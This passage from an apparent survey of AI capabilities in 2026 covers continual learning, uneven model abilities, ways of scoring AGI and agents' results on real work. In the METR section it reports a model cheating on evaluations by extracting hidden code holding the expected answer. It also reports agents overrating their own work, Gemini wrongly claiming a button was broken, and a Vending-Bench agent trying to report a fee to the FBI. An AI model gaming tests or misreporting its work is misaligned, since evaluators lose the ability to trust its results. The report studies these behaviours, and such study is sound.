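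So far, these results come from small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, while leading models may have around a trillion. The tests also don't show that a model can get better at a job. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the new designs were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Hope's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it would be enough.

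A reader of the post suggested that the main shortage is training data. Models learn mostly from books and other finished documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. If that is right, a new memory design might not help much until developers collect records of people or agents learning. There may be an overhang, but the argument for one relies on extrapolation until someone gets these methods to work in a much larger model.

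### Pooling the experience of many copies

Developers already have a slower way to update a model's weights from experience. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how users work with a frozen model for months while the developer collects feedback, and the developer then trains, tests and releases a new version. The new version can gain facts, procedures and judgment from thousands of workplaces, and the developer can check for forgetting before release.

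The delay can be short. Lawfare reports that the coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. If developers updated general-purpose models that often, customers might hardly notice that the models weren't learning continually, at least for skills that many customers need. Pooling works less well for knowledge that matters in only one workplace, such as how a particular biology lab prepares its slides. Some companies may also refuse to let a developer train on their records.

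Patel thinks AI companies are "throwing away the most valuable data" by not learning more from models at work. They train models mostly on tasks that agents can attempt thousands of times in identical copies of the same environment. This is easy to arrange for programming, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout page. Patel considers this an underrated reason agents have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

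In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed makes a similar point about a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. To train it in advance, a company would need experts to design the training data, while a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need them. But real experience is harder to learn from than a simulation, because it often isn't clear which action led to a result or whether the result was good.

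### How optimists and skeptics read the results

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that scaling existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Optimists can point to Opus 5, which, with its weights frozen, improved more than the average student in Li and colleagues' games and was better than Sonnet 5 at applying old lessons to new situations. In their view, notes have worked badly mainly because models were bad at writing and using them, and models are already getting better at both.

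Skeptics such as Sutton, Liu and LeCun think learning on the job requires a different kind of system. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a proposal from March 2026 by Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik. One part of their system would learn by observing, another would learn by acting, and a third would decide when and how to learn, a decision human engineers make today. Skeptics can reply to the optimists that ten attempts at a game involve far less learning than a career does, and that a model that loses more than half of 19 simple facts is far from able to learn a profession. Douglas's prediction also looks doubtful, since all 17 agents in *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, had frozen weights.

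The optimists have the better case on learning facts and procedures, at least over short periods and with clear feedback. The experiments provide little evidence on whether an agent's judgment would keep improving for months in a job where feedback is late or ambiguous.

A long trial of an agent in one job, with frozen weights and good notes, would test both readings. If the agent kept pace with a new employee, Sutton might still refuse to call this learning, but he would have to say what the agent couldn't do. If it soon stopped improving, people who expect notes to be enough should reconsider. If a large model improved for months by changing its own weights, without losing old skills, the overhang argument would look much stronger. That would show that developers can add continual learning, but also that the frozen models had lacked something notes could not replace.

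If a model trained on some experience did much better than a copy that could only read about it, that would also count against notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* made this kind of comparison and concluded that rewriting prompts was not enough in most of its settings. But when the agent's own actions changed the situation it faced next, a written playbook and changes to the weights both helped. The model had only 8 billion weights, and stronger models seem to make better use of their notes, so the best agents of 2026 might benefit more from them.

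## Uneven abilities, and whether they add up to general intelligence

LLMs mostly lack the lasting memory that people have, but in some other abilities the best models are now far ahead of nearly everyone. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this pattern "jagged intelligence". Models do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, and it is hard to predict which. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer in Sri Lanka who told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, even though AI had recently solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad.

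### Proving theorems and judging proposals

The gap between the best and worst abilities grew in 2026. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. GPT-6 Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions news of a proof made via Claude in the proof-checking language Lean, but doesn't discuss it.

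Yet models do badly at choosing the better of two research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a Claude model write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident. A model has to say which proposal that researcher preferred, so guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with the preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort but only 48% at low effort. No other model was clearly better than chance.

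These results are weaker evidence than they seem. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that the models could not search the web.

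Some of the models' errors also look fixable. Each proposal answered a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues left the question out, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

Models do much better at another part of research, choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them choose experiments, read the results and choose again. A separate model wrote all the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. To reach the same score, the best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

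"Research taste" therefore covers at least two abilities. Models can beat experts when each experiment returns a number that measures their progress, but they are poor at predicting experts' opinions of research that nobody has done yet.

### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work before its release in November 2026. On his blog, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI for this purpose as AI that can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and, he says, most actual jobs. By that standard, he considers Fable "almost" AGI.

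In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable studied two existing apps for the keyboard, learned how to change the lights and detect turns of its knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would make $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the trial before Fable could run the business. The trial shows that Fable can plan a business and start preparing one, but not whether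 it can keep one going.

In the third trial, Fable had to make a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. Its next was a children's game about ringing bells. When explaining why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable interpreted the poem confidently without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but found none of them on its own.

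Mollick saw something similar when he asked Fable for original research. Fable found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the research was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to preregister its methods, which means publishing them before seeing the results. Fable wrote some of the plans after earlier results were in, and never published them.

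Mollick is well qualified to judge a business plan or a paper on entrepreneurship, but less qualified to judge a reading of a poem. He chose the tasks, describes one run of each, and had early access to the model. According to a post in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Gary Marcus complained after Astra's launch that enthusiasts get early access and skeptics do not. The education researcher Stephen Downes found Mollick's demonstration convincing but could not afford to test the model himself (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

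The trials still suggest a remaining weakness in taste. Fable was able to make a better website, and did so once Mollick complained, but he had to notice that the first version was dull. By the division-of-labor test, the taste was partly his. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model or his own vague instructions, and a human designer might also have produced a dull website from a vague request. Vague instructions are a weaker excuse for the 182 pages, because any researcher knows that papers should be shorter.

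Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI", but the term is a poor guide to how capable a model is. He also used it in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025), which are far weaker than Fable 5.2. He now says the unevenness is no longer about simple errors or made-up facts, which makes it harder to describe.

### Ten abilities in one score

The ten scores behind Hendrycks and colleagues' totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show how uneven both models were. Each score is out of 10.

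| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Newer models would almost certainly do better, at least at reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues provide no automatic test, so somebody has to assess each new model by hand. They gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, not because they had evidence that all ten matter equally.

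Separate scores help expose "capability contortions", in which a strong ability hides the lack of another. An agent whose context window contains every message from the past week can seem to remember what a customer wanted on Monday, but Khoja and Hiscott point out that keeping every message in context becomes impractical over weeks or months. Web search can likewise hide poor recall. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of very specific factual questions when it had no internet access, but someone who always lets it search would rarely see this.

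A weak ability can also hide a strong one. When an engineer enlarged the puzzles from ARC Prize's early tests without changing their logic, models did much worse, though people would hardly notice the difference. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles, not reasoning about them.

### Averages and weakest links

Adding up the ten scores and taking their average assumes that a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects this assumption and uses a family of averages called generalized means. If a system's scores on *n* abilities are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, the generalized mean is

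*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0, where the formula itself does not work, its limit is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati does not choose one value of *p* but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

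½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*

A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth.

A hypothetical system that scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 0.9 + 0) / 10 = 0.81, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean, with 0.000001 replacing the zero, is (0.9⁹ × 0.000001)^(1/10), or about 0.23. The table also shows the result if the tenth score were 1%. The GPT-5 figures come from Fourati, whose arithmetic mean is one percentage point higher than the published 57%.

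| Way of combining the scores | GPT-5 | Nine scores of 90%, one of 0% | Nine scores of 90%, one of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 58% | 81% | 81% |
| *p* = ½ | 50% | 73% | 75% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 16% | 23% | 57% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Fourati's average over *p* | 24% | 34% | 51% |

Raising the weakest score from 0% to 1% adds 17 points to Fourati's measure and almost nothing to the arithmetic mean. The result therefore depends heavily on a difference that few tests could detect. It also depends on Fourati's choice to replace zeros with one in a million. If Fourati had used 1% instead, the invented system would have scored 51% from the start.

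Fourati defends the measure by pointing out that it gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer to the model's ARC-AGI-2 scores (10% and 18% in two versions) than the arithmetic mean of 58% is. But a test's designers decide how hard it is, and scores on an easier test would have been closer to the arithmetic mean.

The idea behind the measure is better than the numbers. Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting memory. Khoja and Hiscott also say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest part, even though Khoja co-wrote the definition that takes an average. A summary of Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, makes the practical point that a very capable AI cannot automate a whole process if it fails at one critical step.

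However, a weak ability should not always limit the overall score. A deaf person might score close to zero on auditory processing, which would bring their harmonic mean near zero, but deafness does not prevent general intelligence. The averages treat hearing and memory alike because they do not account for what each ability is for.

A more sensible approach is to count how many tasks need the ability. Suppose every task requires *k* of the ten abilities, and every combination is equally common. A system that completely lacks one ability can then do (10 − *k*)/10 of the tasks. That is 90% if each task needs one ability, 70% if each needs three, and none if each needs all ten. The arithmetic mean fits the first case and the weakest-link rule fits the last, while real work is somewhere in between.

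By this reasoning, lacking memory should lower a system's score by much more than 10 points, because nearly any job that lasts longer than a day requires memory. But the loss is smaller if notes can partly replace memory, so the cap on the score depends on whether the definition of AGI allows notes. Deafness limits a person much less, since other people can write things down for them.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take a position close to the weakest-link rule. They treat levels of AGI as a floor of general ability with spikes above it. They add that spikes in the right abilities could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI, so a low floor is weaker evidence of limited usefulness than of limited generality.

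### Astra and the older tests

Another way to combine abilities is to set a pass mark. In late 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten very different tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing Pulitzer-caliber books, making Nobel-caliber discoveries and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. They would count success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, so a system could fail completely at two tasks and still pass.

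In September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That looks too pessimistic for the task about proofs, given Astra's work on Navier–Stokes, and perhaps for the one about quickly learning new video games, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This is a fair objection to the tasks about winning a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel, since nearly every generally intelligent person would fail them.

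The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the decades. These included the ten tasks, Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

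The results it did find were very uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert questions in many fields. These percentages are not on a common scale, so they alone don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer by human standards.

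The AGI Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A different OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the solution is weaker evidence of Astra's abilities than Astra's work checking it. People easily make this mistake when they say that "AI" can prove theorems, run a business and diagnose diseases, since three models could each do one of these things without any of them being general.

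Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. Such gaps would rule out AGI by ARC Prize's rougher criterion, which allows no tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. They would not by themselves rule it out under a definition based on an average score or a pass mark of eight out of ten.

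### Why the abilities are uneven

One explanation is that developers train models most effectively on tasks whose answers they can check. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner says this is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. Nobody has a comparable way to grade a business strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong, or a plan for which summer camps three children should attend. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes AI companies as automating more and more "number-go-up" tasks, while people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

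The contrast between the two tests of research taste fits this explanation, because only *TasteVal* has a number to raise. If the explanation is right, models will become excellent in a new field soon after somebody finds a way to score the work, and will improve more slowly in fields where nobody does. But the explanation must be incomplete, because Fable eventually made a website about Auden that Mollick liked, even though nobody can score a website's charm exactly. Either training on checkable tasks also improves models at other tasks, or models learn a good deal about taste from human writing.

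Poor perception is another explanation. Toner gives the example that in 2024 the best models answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but could not reliably say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In a later experiment, Gemini tried to run an online store and reported that the publish button was broken, but Gemini had failed to click it. Models' perception has improved quickly. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%.

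If perception is the problem, the outlook for new fields is much better, because a model that could see well would improve at reading charts, using software and following diagrams all at once. But perception cannot explain failures that involve only text, such as the chatbots' recommendation to walk to the repair shop and the models' errors on *TASTE*.

A deeper explanation is that models lack *g*, the general factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Karpathy draws a similar contrast between people and models, saying that much of a person's knowledge and problem-solving ability develops together from birth to adulthood. If models' abilities aren't linked in this way, a model's brilliant proof isn't evidence that it will give sensible advice about a car.

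Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that even in people, *g* covers only problems with clear, checkable answers, because no test includes questions such as how to live a good life. On this view, AI has an enormous amount of the intelligence that tests measure and very little of the kind they miss. The essay is right that a test cannot reveal an ability it does not cover, but its further claim that the two kinds are unrelated would need separate evidence.

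Results across models show some sign of a common factor. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and matched it on the other three. *TASTE* is a partial exception, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it despite being among the best models at general agent tasks.

Even with this kind of correlation, a single model's abilities can be uneven. One model could be better than another at everything while both were brilliant at mathematics and poor at judging proposals. If a model does well in other fields, we can therefore predict fairly safely that it will do better than its predecessor in an untested one, but we can say much less about how it will compare with people there.

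Toner adds explanations that have more to do with the setting than the model. A colleague of hers manages research grants at Georgetown University, where some of the guidance is out of date and the job depends on knowing whom to call. Nobody could paste all of that into a context window. Other work involves opponents who try to trick the AI, or must be done in person. These obstacles limit an agent's usefulness even if it is as intelligent as the people now doing the work.

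### People are uneven too

When critics object that LLMs' abilities are uneven, defenders can cite Chen and colleagues' point that no person masters everything either. We don't conclude that a mathematician lacks general intelligence because she is bad at planning a holiday.

Morris and colleagues accept this and build it into their measure. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result, *z*, shows how far the model is above or below the average person. They limit it to between −3 and 3 so that one superhuman result does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's *z*-scores:

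*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)²)

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the *z*-scores. The index is zero for a model that is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind on every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrated the index with a math competition and a test of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in math and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and its index was 0.91, so it was more capable and less uneven.

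These index values compare models with groups of people, but any individual would have an index above zero too. If people's scores on the two tests follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 15 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, but only about one in 400 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This estimate is rough because it uses only two tasks and the human averages came from different groups. But it shows that the reply that people are uneven too can be right for one model and wrong for another.

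The reply that people's abilities are uneven too is strongest against the demand that a general intelligence have no weak spots. It gives less support to the claim that a long list of successes proves generality, because we still expect a mathematician who cannot plan a holiday to know that a car has to be at the repair shop before anyone there can fix it.

Unfamiliar weaknesses also make a system harder to use. The economist Joshua Gans points out in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* that all technologies are good at some things and bad at others, but with AI "we don't know which is which". An employer can keep a worker with a known weakness away from certain tasks, but somebody may have to check everything an agent does, including the many parts it does better than they could.

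## How agents do in real work, and why they fail there

Several organizations now measure how much of people's real work agents can complete. The share is rising fast, but it is much lower than one might expect from models that prove famous theorems.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Slow adoption can hardly explain agents' failures at OpenAI. Its researchers get new models before anyone else, and in October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

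Agents did much better at some kinds of work than at others. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

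Some of the improvement may have come from how the researchers used the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they have learned what agents do well, the success rate could rise without any change in the agents, but if they now give agents harder tasks, the rate understates the progress.

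OpenAI's earlier figures, from September, included tasks in which people had helped. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI pointed out that OpenAI also excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome from its charts.

Agents can be very useful even if they fail at more than half of the longer tasks. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). These are hypothetical choices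 by employees of a company that sells agents, but they make sense if failures do little harm. About two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, so one failure did not have to hold up the rest. Checking the agents' work is probably a bigger burden, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

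### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they consider the agent's work at least as good.

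When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

The testers tried hard to keep a poor setup from hiding what the models could do. Agents had more than 30 professional programs, a powerful processor for tasks such as rendering, and up to 24 hours for each project. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The testers also added a second agent, a critic that opened the finished files, checked them against the client's instructions and sent flawed work back. They found this useful because the first agent usually overrated its own work.

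Even so, Fable 5 failed on 84% of the projects. In one, it redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but crude prongs made it look unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of rendered from its 3D model. The 3D model was malformed, which a judge could discover only by opening the file. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge put Opus 4.8's automation rate at 18.8%, more than twice the rate from human judges.

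Even a high score would not show that agents could replace freelancers completely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already found out what the client wants and gathered the files.

### How long a task can agents do?

METR, the organization whose early results Aschenbrenner cited, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives the same tasks to agents and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success. Such a curve has the form

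*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

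METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about 2 hours for o3, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth has sped up since the study that found the seven-month doubling time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023.

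Models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated", and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

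In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse when a task required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

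### Clean tasks and messy ones

Most of METR's original tasks are clean, meaning the instructions contain everything a newcomer needs and software can check the answer. Work in a company is usually messier because it depends on earlier conversations and on knowing the existing code, and often nobody can say exactly what counts as success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Separately, the maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, objecting that the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions.

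Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Using internal company figures, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of that gap arises because METR timed professionals who were new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take one of METR's professionals more than two hours. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only a factor of about three or four, which messiness might explain.

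METR also tested whether AI makes programmers faster in a 2025 trial, where 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected to save 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that they had saved 20%. They used tools from early 2025, so this is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speedup, but many developers did not want to work without AI, or held back tasks they did not want to do without it, which made the newer estimate unreliable and probably too low. The first trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of how much AI helps them, including those of OpenAI's researchers.

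In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on the regular work of their research organization, Epoch AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch has for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard.

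Each view can explain why messy work is harder. The work may depend on information nobody has given the agent, or on a sense of what is good that the model lacks. One of Epoch's tasks helps separate these explanations. Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed in too much to communicate clearly, while a human designer made a simple chart. Missing information is a poor explanation for that failure, since the model had so many examples to work from.

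### How errors compound

An agent has many chances to go wrong on a long job. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of errors at other steps, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

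An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Time horizons could therefore grow quickly just because models make fewer errors, without any new kind of ability.

The assumption of independence fails when agents notice and repair their errors. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of every ten errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This is one reason agents do well at programming, where a failed test often reveals a mistake before it does any harm. The assumption also fails when one error causes others. An agent that misunderstands a request may carry out every later step correctly and still produce something useless.

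In METR's tests, an agent's success depends largely on the task rather than on luck. METR has each agent attempt each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at tasks that take people about two hours, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of them. Instead, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Trying again would have made no difference on most of these tasks.

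OpenAI's figures also suggest this. If the risk of error were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, so a rate of 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual rate for tasks twice as long was 35%, although researchers may have been more careful about which long tasks they gave to agents. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects get longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

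This is evidence against lost memory being the main cause of failure on the freelance projects, because a long project should strain an agent's memory more than a short one. The evidence is not conclusive, since a project that takes a person a day may take an agent only a few steps.

### From a failing shop to price-fixing

Running a business is a better test of whether an agent can keep going, because there is no final answer to submit and an early mistake can cost money for months. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests agents in real and simulated businesses, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the agent could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but the shop was not profitable because the agent's mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. For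 example, it gave Anthropic employees a discount even though they were nearly all of its customers.

The shop did better in a second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so it is impossible to tell which changes helped.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy the goods, while people restocked the machines for a fee. Needing people to restock the machines limits what such an agent can do alone, but it has little to do with intelligence.

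Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version, makes it easier to compare models. In the first version, from early 2025, the same model could make a profit in one run and fail in the next. One agent decided that the daily fee for its machine was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Andon Labs found no clear connection between these failures and when the context window filled up, so lost memory was probably not the main cause.

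In the second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's context window holds 69,000 tokens, and the software trims the history when it exceeds that limit, but the agent can keep notes and set reminders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version also added dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and that each model's score is the average of five runs.

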